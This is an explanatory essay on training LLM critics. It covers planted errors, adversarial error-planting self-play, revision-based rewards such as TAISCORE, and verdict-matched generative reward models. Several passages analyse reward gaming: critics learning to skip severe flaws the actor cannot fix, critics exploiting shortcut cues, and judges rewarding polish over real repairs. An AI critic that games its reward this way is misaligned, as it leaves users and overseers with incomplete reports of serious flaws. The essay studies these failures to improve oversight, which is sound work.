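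Training a critic on errors planted by a language model can be worse than not training it at all. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, compared ways of producing critiques to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They scored each critic by how often its corrections of mathematical and scientific solutions were right. In the planted-error version, the model inserted an error into a correct solution, then critiqued and corrected the result. In the version that worked best, the model critiqued solutions from seven other models by comparing each with a correct solution to the same problem.

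The untrained model scored 53.0%. After training on 170,000 examples, the version with reference solutions scored 58.3%, while the planted-error version fell to 49.0%. Tang and colleagues found that the model's planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Training on more of them gave the critic more practice at finding mistakes that real solutions seldom contain.

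Nobody checked that these errors could fool a critic, so the result is a warning about careless automatic planting rather than direct evidence against the procedure behind CriticGPT. The better alternative can't be used for essays either, because it needs a correct solution to compare against. A strong essay on the same subject may make a different argument, so a difference between the two isn't necessarily a flaw in either.

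Imitating natural errors closely may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to notice their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted a wrong step and an admission of the mistake before one or more of the correct steps. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

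The researchers based the inserted errors on mistakes that similar models had made. For multiplication, they took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 synthetic ones for the same step. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly matched a synthetic one. Yet Google's Gemma 3 recognized 83% of synthetic multiplication errors and only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of synthetic errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40% of them.

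Much of this failure may not apply to a critic. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned by imitation without any reward, and had to stop partway through a solution to flag an error. A separate critic reads a finished answer that it didn't write. However, it does seem relevant that errors of the same type and frequency can still differ in where they occur. A model makes natural errors where its own reasoning goes wrong, whereas these researchers placed synthetic errors at random. If a critic comes from the same base model as the actor, the reasoning that misled the actor may also mislead the critic.

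### Where planted errors have helped

The case for planted errors is strongest when natural errors are available but reliable labels are not. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that operate computers and phones. The critic takes the task, the screen and the agent's next action, and judges whether the action is correct. Failed runs contain many wrong actions, but it is hard to identify which step caused the failure, and successful runs can also contain useless steps.

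The researchers studied how such agents fail and wrote rules that turn correct actions into typical mistakes. One rule inserts typing before the click that activates a text field, and another ends the task too early. Others make the agent repeat a click that already worked or click on the wrong button. The researchers then told GPT-4o the type of each mistake and had it explain the mistake. The resulting dataset has about 150,000 wrong actions and 160,000 correct ones.

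The test used 738 actions that a real agent had proposed, with human experts judging each one. These were therefore natural errors:

| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.3% |
| Trained on 50,000 wrong actions labeled by GPT-4o, plus correct ones | 55.4% |
| Trained on 50,000 planted wrong actions, plus correct ones | 60.0% |
| Full planted data, imitation only | 63.1% |
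| Full planted data, imitation and reinforcement learning | 68.0% |

With 738 test actions, the gain from 58.3% to 60.0% could easily be chance. The final result is a clearer improvement and roughly matches GPT-5's 68.2% on the same test. The natural errors labeled by GPT-4o did not help, presumably because many of the labels were wrong. A developer without trustworthy labels for real errors can therefore get better results by training on slightly artificial errors with reliable labels.

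These errors are easier to define than flaws in an essay, since almost anyone would agree that clicking the wrong button is an error. Using the critic also raised an agent's score on a benchmark of computer tasks only modestly, from 29.2% to 31.0%.

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted six kinds of error into answers to questions about financial documents, including wrong dates, wrong figures and claims that can't be confirmed from the document. They then trained several small models to mark and correct the errors. The best one, based on Microsoft's Phi-4, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.5 on detecting whether a passage had an error, compared with 90.3 for OpenAI's o3.

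The test passages also appear to contain inserted errors, so we can't infer from this result how well the models would detect natural ones. In one published example, the inserted error is a sentence about "confidential environmental initiatives" in an answer about the interest on a company's bonds. A model might learn to flag such a sentence because it sounds out of place, without checking the document. Tests on a second collection of inserted errors, drawn from general knowledge, give slight evidence of this. The trained Phi-4 detected errors better than o3, but o3 corrected them better, which Tan and colleagues attribute to o3's better fact-checking.

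### Training models to plant errors

Paying people to plant subtle errors is slow, and McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do it. They thought this could produce errors closer to the ones an assistant normally makes. More recent work suggests that whether it does depends heavily on how the model learns to plant them.

Simply asking a model for bugs is still common. *Tricky²* (2026) uses GPT-5 and a smaller open model to add exactly one bug, chosen from a fixed list of types, to each program. It notes that natural faults would be more realistic but are infeasible to collect at scale. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that plain prompting produced superficial one-line changes that taught a bug-fixing model little. Removing larger pieces of code or drawing on a project's past changes worked better. The paper also uses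 the model's failed repairs as new bugs, which are natural errors because the model was trying to fix the code.

The next step is to reward a model for planting errors that a critic misses. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics. A "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a solution to introduce an error, and a critic judges the step. If the critic finds the error, it earns +1 and the generator −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. The critic also judges correct steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything.

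This game needs an independent check that the altered step is wrong. A generator rewarded only for getting a step past the critic could leave the step correct, and the critic would then be penalized for correctly accepting it. Chen and colleagues therefore had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the original step led to the correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did.

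The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the mistakes that models made. This is encouraging because training on planted errors improved the critic's accuracy on natural ones. But the referee relies on the correct final answer, which an open-ended task doesn't have. A developer would need a rater or a judge to decide whether the alteration did any harm, and the generator could learn to exploit the mistakes that the rater or judge makes.

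A referee also doesn't ensure that planted errors are realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a single model alternates between planting bugs and fixing them. Unit tests confirm that each bug breaks the program, and the planter gets the most reward for bugs that the fixer repairs only some of the time. At first the fixer improved on realistic bugs too. Later it got worse on them, especially on bugs that people had written or edited, while the planter drifted toward difficult bugs unlike any found in practice.

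The remedy was a reference set of 900 realistic bugs. The planter earned a bonus when its edits resembled the reference bugs, and the fixer practiced on some of the reference bugs directly. These are the shares of bugs repaired on 127 test tasks:

| Where the bug came from | Self-play alone | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A person altered correct code | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| A person edited a model's failed program | 31.5% | 37.0% |
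| Natural error by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Natural error by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |

The first row covers planted bugs, although the benchmark describes them as human-written. The last two rows cover natural errors, which models made while attempting the task. The fixer repaired well over half of the planted bugs but only about a tenth of the natural errors, or a fifth with the reference set. Part of this gap reflects difficulty, because a small edit to correct code is easier to undo than a failed attempt at a hard task is to repair. But a developer who tested only on planted bugs would have badly overestimated the fixer's performance on natural errors.

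The bonus and the direct practice helped much more together than alone. Self-play repaired 29.1% of bugs on average. Adding either one raised this to 29.5% or 30.9%, and adding both raised it to 36.1%. The choice of reference bugs also changed which kinds of bug the fixer handled best, so they should come from the setting where people will use the model.

These experiments trained a model to fix code, and no one has tested whether a critic would benefit as much. The approach does suit rare errors, because Choi and colleagues saw gains with as few as 50 reference bugs. If 1% of answers contain a severe flaw, finding 50 means carefully checking about 5,000 answers, which is laborious but possible. Using the critic to choose which answers to check would reduce that work, but it would fill the reference set with flaws the critic already catches.

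### Planting a flaw in an essay or a memo

Some flaws are as easy to plant in prose as bugs are in code. *Evian* (2026), which tests ways to audit training data for models that answer questions about images, uses a language model to plant errors in three stages. The model first checks whether a response contains reasoning or specific knowledge, then picks a suitable type of error, and then rewrites the response to include it. The first stage avoids errors unrelated to the content, such as a wrong date in a response that had no dates.

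A flaw in a strategy memo may not be in any one sentence. Suppose a memo advises a small bakery chain to start selling through supermarkets. The original memo explains that supermarkets take 90 days to pay, so the bakery will need a loan. To plant a flaw, someone removes this explanation and changes the cash forecast so that the supermarkets pay immediately. Every paragraph still reads well, and the sales estimates may be sound, but a bakery that followed the advice could run out of cash.

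Other flaws are harder to plant with confidence, because someone could reasonably deny that they are flaws:

| Flaw | How to plant it | Why it might not be a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Change the expected sales from 40,000 loaves to 400,000 | Little room for doubt if the source is available |
| Unsupported cause | Change "sales rose after the campaign" to "because of the campaign" | Other evidence in the memo may support the claim |
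| Missing risk | Remove the payment delay and everything that refers to it | The owner may already have a loan arranged |
| Weak recommendation | Keep the analysis but recommend the second-best option | Some experts may prefer that option |
| Dull ending | Replace the last paragraph with a summary | Some readers like summaries |

Unit tests can often confirm that an edit broke a piece of code, but someone has to judge whether an edit made a memo worse. The developer could show independent raters the planter's description of the flaw and ask whether it matters. This would be better than asking them to compare the original with the altered version, because they might miss a subtle flaw, and subtle flaws are the most useful ones to plant. The developer can then discard alterations on which the raters disagree.

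Raters also need a different test for whether a critique has found the flaw. The critique should explain that the plan assumes immediate payment, but it can quote the forecast, the recommendation or nothing. "The financial section needs more detail" shouldn't count, even if it quotes the altered forecast, because the owner wouldn't learn about the cash shortage. The CriticGPT experiments offer little guidance here because McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread across many lines.

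Removing material from a finished memo can leave traces, such as a hiring plan that still mentions the loan. Putting the flaw in the actor's instructions avoids this. If the brief wrongly says that supermarkets pay on delivery, the actor will probably base the forecast, the hiring plan and the recommendation on that assumption, leaving no visible edit. The flaw may also resemble natural errors more closely, because bad plans often start from a bad assumption. The critic would need access to the correct payment terms, or at least enough general knowledge to question the false ones.

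Mediocrity is probably the hardest flaw to plant. A memo can be accurate and well organized but lack the idea that would have made it valuable. A developer could create this flaw by taking an excellent memo and removing its best idea, such as selling frozen dough to supermarkets so that less bread goes to waste. To find the flaw, a critic would have to come up with the missing idea. It might instead propose a different idea that is equally good, and a rater checking for the removed one would mark the flaw as missed.

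## Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

The critic can be rewarded according to how much the bakery memo improves when the actor revises it using the critique. It then earns credit for pointing out the missing idea, or any other idea that helps as much, and nobody has to know in advance what was wrong with the memo.

Revision-based rewards work this way. The actor writes a first answer y₀, reads the critique c and writes a revision y₁. With S for whatever scores the answers, the critique's reward is

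r(x, y₀, c) = S(y₁) − S(y₀).

When training compares several critiques of the same answer, subtracting that answer's score, S(y₀), shifts all their rewards equally and doesn't change how they compare. The quality of the reward therefore depends on how well S can score the revision.

### Revisions that tests or an answer key can check

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used unit tests as S. Their critic, CTRL, earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It first learned to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to test results, and then trained with GRPO while the actor, Qwen2.5-Coder, stayed fixed. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the actor's first attempts solved 7.88% of the problems. The table gives the effect of one revision, as a percentage of all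 problems:

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Imitation only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Imitation led to more repairs, but it also broke enough working programs to cancel the benefit. Reinforcement learning led to more repairs and broke fewer working programs. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, though the untrained critic helped it more on a second benchmark.

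A critic has to recognize answers that are already right so that revision doesn't make them wrong, and a reward for the revision alone may not teach this. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried several such rewards on school mathematics. When they rewarded correct revisions, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but leading to few corrections of wrong ones. When the reward was 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic prompted more corrections but also caused more right answers to become wrong. With each reward, the critic got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind.

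Xi and colleagues' solution is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only for correctly judging whether the answer is right. The second stage adds the reward for a correct revision, keeps the first reward and penalizes drift from the first-stage critic. They report gains for Qwen2.5-7B of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks.

A critic can also judge answers well without helping to fix them. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a critic by imitation that gave the right verdict on 80.6% of solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, up from 51.8% without training. Yet revising with its critiques raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%, and the critiques usually located errors without explaining how to correct them. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised accuracy after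 revision to 18.5%, and a further stage that also rewarded correct revisions raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger base model, the further stage raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 56.3%. Some of the further stage's gain with either model may come simply from longer training.

### Letting a judge score the revision

Essays and advice can't be checked by running tests, so a judge has to score the revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the actor writes five revisions for each critique. A judge compares each revision with the first answer twice, once in each order. The "critique utility" (CU) is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half. Seven wins, one tie and two losses give a CU of 0.75.

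DPO would use only the ranking of two critiques. Yu and colleagues start from the same theory but keep the size of the reward, by minimizing

[ log( κ(c | x, y₀) / κ_ref(c | x, y₀) ) + log Z − CU(c) / β ]²,

where Z is the average of exp(CU / β) over four critiques of the same answer. The loss is zero when the critic has raised the probability of high-utility critiques, and lowered that of low-utility ones, by exactly the amounts that the theory prescribes.

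They compared this with training on the judge's preferences between critiques, using the same critiques. With Llama 3 8B as the critic and GPT-4 as the evaluator, average utility was 84.3% after training on revisions, 72.9% after training on critique preferences, and 75.8% without training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, 71.0% of revised answers were right with the revision-trained critic, compared with 60.8% with the preference-trained critic and 58.1% with the untrained one. Training on a judge's preferences can therefore make a critic better at correcting answers, at least on problems that a large judge can probably solve by itself.

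Raters also compared the two trained critics on 200 answers. They preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques 38.0% to 29.5%, with the rest ties, and the revisions based on them by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. On question answering, they preferred the other critic's critiques (40.0% to 32.5%) but still preferred the revisions based on the revision-trained critic's critiques (47.5% to 37.5%). With only 40 answers per task, that reversal could be chance. But it fits the raters' explanations, which suggest that training on critique preferences produced thorough analysis but vaguer advice.

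### The credit problem

In the same experiments, actors that revised their answers without any critique reached a utility of 72.6%, almost as high as with an untrained critic. A better revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was good.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how often a model repaired flaws planted in answers, mainly about code, mathematics and logic, with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the flaws when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when feedback explained the fix. When told only that the answer was wrong, it repaired 89.7%, so this feedback gave more than a third of the gain that came from explaining the fix.

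Suppose an actor with these repair rates revises an answer once after a correct critique and once after an irrelevant one, which helps no more than having no feedback. The chance that only the correct critique leads to a repair is

0.956 × (1 − 0.863) ≈ 13%,

and the chance that only the irrelevant one does is 0.863 × (1 − 0.956) ≈ 4%. In the other 83% of cases, both revisions succeed or both fail, so the outcome can't separate the critiques. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, which repaired 42.7% of flaws without feedback and 77.9% with it, the outcomes would differ in 54% of cases. As actors become more capable, their revisions reveal less about the critiques they read.

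The opposite mistake happens when a critique is right but the actor can't carry it out. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a critic with 8 billion parameters proposed local changes to a martial-arts story, such as adding a rival, and the actor made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. A judge rated the larger model's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the actor adopted only pieces of it, and its revision was rated 3.50 for how well it followed the critique, compared with 8.75 for the revision based on the smaller model's critique.

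They picked that case to illustrate the problem, and the average effect over 1,000 writing tasks was much smaller. With the same actor, the larger critic's critiques scored 0.13 points higher in quality but 0.22 lower in how well the actor followed them, and the revisions still improved slightly more. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter actor with a 32-billion-parameter one, while keeping the critique fixed, had a larger effect, raising the rating for following the critique by 1.00 and the improvement in the answer by 0.31.

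Even very good feedback can fail to correct an actor's answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave actors up to ten further attempts at problems with known answers. After each wrong attempt, a second model that had the correct answer wrote targeted feedback without revealing it. Every actor still ended below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7, a judge attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the dataset, to the actor's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Different actors got stuck on different problems, so a critique that one actor can use may not help another. The actors date from early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

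### How TAISCORE assigns credit

Kim and colleagues designed TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) to reward a critique only when the improvement follows from it. Training the critic on one task works as follows:

1. The current actor writes a first answer, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
2. The actor revises the same first answer four times, once for each critique.
3. For each critique, a judge (gpt-oss-120B) reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together.
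4. The judge gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10, and then a final score from 1 to 10.
5. GRPO turns the four final scores into advantages and updates the critic.

The diagnostic scores cover these questions:

- **Critique quality:** Is the critique faithful to the answer, specific, important and actionable?
- **Uptake:** Does the revision actually follow the critique?
- **Targeted gain:** Is the revision better on the issue that the critique raised?
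- **Faithfulness:** Do the critique and the revision stick to the original task?

The judge writes the four diagnostic scores first so that they can guide its overall assessment. It then gives a final score, which is not an average of the four and is the only score used as the reward. The judge is instructed to give low scores when a critique is generic or when the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

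As an invented example, suppose the bakery memo assumes that supermarkets pay immediately, and the critic writes these four critiques:

| Critique | What the actor does | Final score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo never says which supermarket to approach first | Adds a choice with reasons | 8 | +1.41 |
| The introduction repeats the summary | Cuts the repetition | 6 | +0.47 |
| The memo needs more depth | Improves the pricing section on its own initiative | 3 | −0.94 |
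| Supermarkets pay after 90 days, so the bakery could run out of cash | Adds "payment terms may vary" and keeps the old forecast | 3 | −0.94 |

The mean score is 5 and the standard deviation is √4.5, or about 2.12, so the first critique's advantage is (8 − 5) / 2.12 = 1.41. A reward for the revision alone might have scored the third critique as highly as the first, because the memo improved. TAISCORE avoids this mistake, but it gives the fourth critique, which reports the most serious flaw, the same negative advantage as the empty request for more depth.

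The actor is also trained. The updated critic comments on the actor's answers to new tasks, and the actor revises them. A judge that doesn't see the critiques compares each revision with the first answer. When the judge prefers the revision, the two can form a DPO pair, with the first answer as the rejected text. This teaches the actor to write first answers that are closer to the revisions.

Training alternates between the critic and the actor for three rounds, each using 2,000 tasks for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the actor. Kim and colleagues call this co-evolution. It is meant to keep the critic suited to the actor, since an improved actor makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice.

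### Results on writing and research tasks

The cleanest test comes before any actor training. The actor, Qwen3-8B, revised the same first answers to prompts from WritingBench, a writing benchmark, and only the feedback changed. The first answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback to the actor | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| Critic trained with TAISCORE (8B) | +2.78 |
| Critic trained on the revision's quality alone (8B) | +2.11 |
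| Critic trained on the critique's quality alone (8B) | +1.90 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| TAISCORE critique of a different answer | +0.55 |

The shuffled critiques in the last row serve as a control. They have the same style and level of detail as the matched ones but concern other answers, and they helped less than no critique. The benefit must therefore come from comments specific to the answer being revised. About a third of the full gain came without any critique, which leaves 1.81 points for the critique itself.

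After DPO, the actor's first answers scored 75.96 with the TAISCORE critic and 76.72 with co-evolution. Training on revisions prompted by the untrained 120B critic raised the actor's score to 75.41, which accounts for about 70% of the total gain. The actor scored 75.63 with the critic trained on revision quality alone, so TAISCORE's advantage over that critic shrank to 0.33 points. Each score averages three sets of answers from one trained actor. The sets differed little, but repeating the training could produce larger differences, so the direct revisions are better evidence for TAISCORE over the simpler reward. The case for co-evolution is somewhat stronger, because it also improved on the single-stage critic on every measure of the two other benchmarks.

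Three raters compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained actor to the original on 42 prompts and the original on 3. The TAISCORE-trained actor also beat the actor trained with the untrained 120B critic, 35 to 7, and co-evolution beat TAISCORE alone, 36 to 5. People evidently noticed the improvement too, but the raters didn't compare TAISCORE with the critic trained on revision quality alone, where the automatic scores were closest.

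Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 critiques and their revisions with the same instructions. Its top choice among four critiques matched the original judge's for 89.5% of prompts, where any overlap counted as a match if several critiques tied for first place. Among pairs of critiques that neither judge scored as tied, the two judges agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

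The actor improved most when its critic had been trained for it specifically. The researchers trained two more critics with TAISCORE, one for Llama-3.2-3B and one for Qwen3-4B, and used them and the critic trained for Qwen3-8B to train the Qwen3-8B actor. The matched critic raised the actor's score by 3.63 points, and the others raised it by 2.29 and 2.75. The untrained 120B critic had raised it by 3.08, more than either mismatched critic. A developer who changes the actor may therefore lose the advantage of having trained the critic.

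### Useful critiques and true ones

These rewards measure whether a critique leads a particular actor to write something that a particular judge scores higher, so they can penalize a critique that reports a real flaw. The fourth critique of the bakery memo was true and important, but training made it less likely because the actor couldn't rebuild the forecast. The bakery's owner would still want to hear about the cash shortage, even if the actor can't fix it. The TAISCORE prompt makes the preference for fixable flaws explicit by reserving high scores for "important, fixable issues".

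Suppose the judge gives 9 when the actor repairs a severe flaw and 3 when it fails. A small improvement to the wording scores 6, and the actor manages it 90% of the time, for an average of 5.7. If p is the chance that the actor repairs the severe flaw, reporting it pays better only when

3 + 6p > 5.7, or p > 45%.

A critic that can make only a few comments would therefore learn to comment on the wording whenever the severe flaw is too hard for the actor to fix. None of the experiments rules this out, and the benefit of matching suggests that critics do adapt to what their actors can do. Co-evolution might help as the actor improves, but it trains the actor only on revisions that the judge preferred, so the actor gets little practice at repairs that keep failing. Using a stronger actor to write the revisions during training would reward more of the critiques that are hard to act on. The critic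 would then suit its own actor less well, which may be acceptable if people will read the critiques.

Easy polish is also a danger because judges may fail to notice a substantive repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had repaired the planted flaw, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time and otherwise chose the flawed answer or called a tie. Without feedback, more of Gemini 3 Flash's changes concerned style. When an answer and its flawed copy differed only in the planted flaw, the judge chose the sound one at least 96% of the time, so it could detect the flaw, but other differences between the texts could outweigh it.

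When the test used real users' complaints instead of planted flaws, the judge chose the repaired answer only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because the researchers used another automatic check to decide which revisions had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with people was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On planted flaws, where the check had a description of the correct fix, its kappa was 0.81.

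The high agreement on planted flaws supports the design of TAISCORE, whose judge is also told what the revision was supposed to change. But this information comes from the critic and may be false. Suppose the critic recommends that the "/safedir" function close the file before returning it. The actor makes the change, and the function now returns a file that can't be read. A unit test would catch the mistake, but a judge that makes the same error as the critic could give high marks for the critique's specificity, the revision's faithfulness to the critique, and improvement on the stated issue.

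A judge is also more likely to miss flaws that it couldn't repair itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions by Qwen3-8B, one of which had repaired the flaw. Gemini picked the repaired revision 87.7% of the time for flaws it could repair without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for flaws it had needed feedback to repair.

The experiments rule out some simpler explanations of the gains. The shuffled critiques show that the actor isn't just responding to text that looks like a critique. The second judge makes it unlikely that the rewards reflect the quirks of a single model, and the raters' preferences show that people could see the improvements too. But two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found that training with any of several judges, including the critic itself, gave similar results, and only the weakest judge did clearly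 worse. GPT-4 measured those results, so a bias common to all the judges could have gone unnoticed.

Yu and colleagues checked answers against answer keys and found that judged revisions can make them more accurate. Co-evolution made the actor's research reports more complete, raising the share of reference points they supported from 71.9% to 76.1%, while the share they contradicted fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.03%. But all of these results measure answers, and a critic can improve its actor's answers while making false claims or leaving out the worst flaws.

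A developer could use planted errors to test directly whether training has taught a critic not to report flaws its actor can't fix. The developer would plant severe flaws, give the actor a correct description of each one, and sort the flaws by whether the actor could repair them. The developer would then compare the critic's catch rate on each group before and after training.

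## Rewarding a critique by the verdict it reaches

A critic can also be rewarded without any revision, so a critique isn't penalized because the actor couldn't carry it out. The critic reads a task and two answers, critiques both, and receives the reward if its final verdict on which is better matches a recorded preference. Researchers call this kind of critic a generative reward model, because it ranks answers as a reward model does but writes its reasons first. A simple program can check the verdict, and large collections of preference data already exist, so the method applies to essays as easily as to mathematics.

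Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a critic this way for questions about images. They used about 40,000 pairs of answers in which people or GPT-based annotators had marked the better answer or a tie. Each critique earned

r = 0.9 × preference match + 0.1 × format,

where preference match is 1 if the verdict agrees with the label and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the critic puts its reasoning and verdict in the required places. A correctly formatted critique therefore earns 1.0 with the right verdict and 0.1 with the wrong one.

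The researchers discarded the GPT explanations that came with the data so that the critic would work out its own reasons. After training with GRPO, the critic's average accuracy on two judging benchmarks rose from 62.0% to 68.1%. The critic also got better at answering questions about images, although it had been trained only to compare other models' answers.

The reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. Once every critique follows the format, GRPO gives the same advantage to all critiques of a pair that reach the right verdict, whether they identified the decisive flaw or only praised the layout.

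### Right verdicts by luck

In mathematics, a wrong argument rarely ends in the right number, but a comparison usually has only two possible verdicts, so a critic that chooses at random is right about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The critic calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. A person also prefers the first, but because the second wrongly blames the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. The critic receives the full reward because its verdict matches the person's, even though it missed the error.

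As an illustration, suppose that 40% of critiques are sound and always reach the right verdict, while the other 60% guess. Half of the guesses are right, so 40% + 30% = 70% of critiques earn the reward, and 30 / 70 ≈ 43% of the rewarded critiques are unsound. With s for the share of sound critiques, the unsound share of the rewarded ones is

0.5(1 − s) / [s + 0.5(1 − s)] = (1 − s) / (1 + s).

Even if 80% of critiques were sound, 11% of the rewarded ones would not be.

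The Alibaba researchers measured this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare critics' reasons with human-written reasons for the same pairs. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

Guessing may not fully explain why 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's right verdicts came with flawed critiques. If the model guessed whenever its critique was flawed, lucky verdicts would be as common as wrong ones. It chose correctly on 80.4% of pairs and wrongly on 19.6%, so flawed critiques would accompany only about 24% of its right verdicts (19.6 / 80.4). Either some flawed critiques relied on a cue that predicts the label better than chance, or the comparison counted some sound critiques as flawed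 because they made a different point from the person's.

Such cues are a bigger danger to training than guesses. A guess gets an average reward of 0.5 and a sound critique gets 1, so guesses add noise, but training still favors sound critiques. If a shortcut such as preferring the more detailed answer matches 90% of the labels, it gets 0.9 on average, and sound critiques have little advantage. When the labels are biased toward a style, the shortcut can even get a higher reward than an accurate judgment of the content.

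### Learning from written feedback

A person's written reasons contain much more information than their vote. Saunders and colleagues' critic learned by imitating people's critiques of summaries. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected written feedback on a much wider range of tasks. They recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries to comment on answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. Each comment was 2 to 10 sentences long and began by stating how helpful the answer was. Other people then edited some of the answers based on the feedback.

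The researchers trained one model to write such feedback and another to edit answers with it. When the edit model was trained only to imitate human edits, it often copied the original answer unchanged. Human edits keep most of the text, so a model that copies everything still predicts most words correctly. The researchers therefore also trained it on pairs of good and bad edits, where the bad edits ignored the feedback or changed nothing.

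In March 2025, this system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, ahead of DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4). The score comes from the system's best setting, which generated many drafts, comments and edits, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

Imitation involves no verdict to guess, and agreement among people takes the place of ground truth. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept only the three whose overall ratings agreed most, because outliers in the early data tended to be mistaken. This removes careless comments, but it can also remove the most valuable ones. Suppose that each of five people has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle, severe flaw and lowers their rating if they do. At least one person notices it in 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67% of cases, but three or more do in only about 6%. In the remaining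 61%, one or two people notice the flaw, and the filter would probably keep three who missed it.

### Rewarding the person's reasons

The Alibaba researchers combine the two approaches by paying a bonus when the critic's reasons match a person's. Their human critiques come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a later NVIDIA dataset. First they tested whether a language model could recognize sound critiques automatically, using 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. The table gives each model's accuracy:

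| Model | Judges the critique directly | Compares its main points with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

With only 49 critiques, each figure could easily be off by ten points, but the differences between the columns are large. The person's critique evidently supplied judgment that the models lacked.

The critic's reward, with GPT-5 mini making the comparison, is

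- −1 if the format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the reasons don't match, and
- 1 + λ if both match, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The critic's reasons match the person's if their F1 score, measured against the person's decisive points, is above 0.5. If the person makes two points and the critic makes three, including both of the person's, then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the critic gets the bonus.

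The rule can penalize a critique for being more complete than the person's. When the person reports a fatal error, the rule counts only that error from their critique. A critic that reports it along with two other decisive flaws has precision of 1/3 and recall of 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus, even if all three flaws are real. Using recall alone would avoid this, but when the researchers tried it, the critic learned to make far too many points and did worse on benchmarks. With F1, long training led the critic to repeat the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

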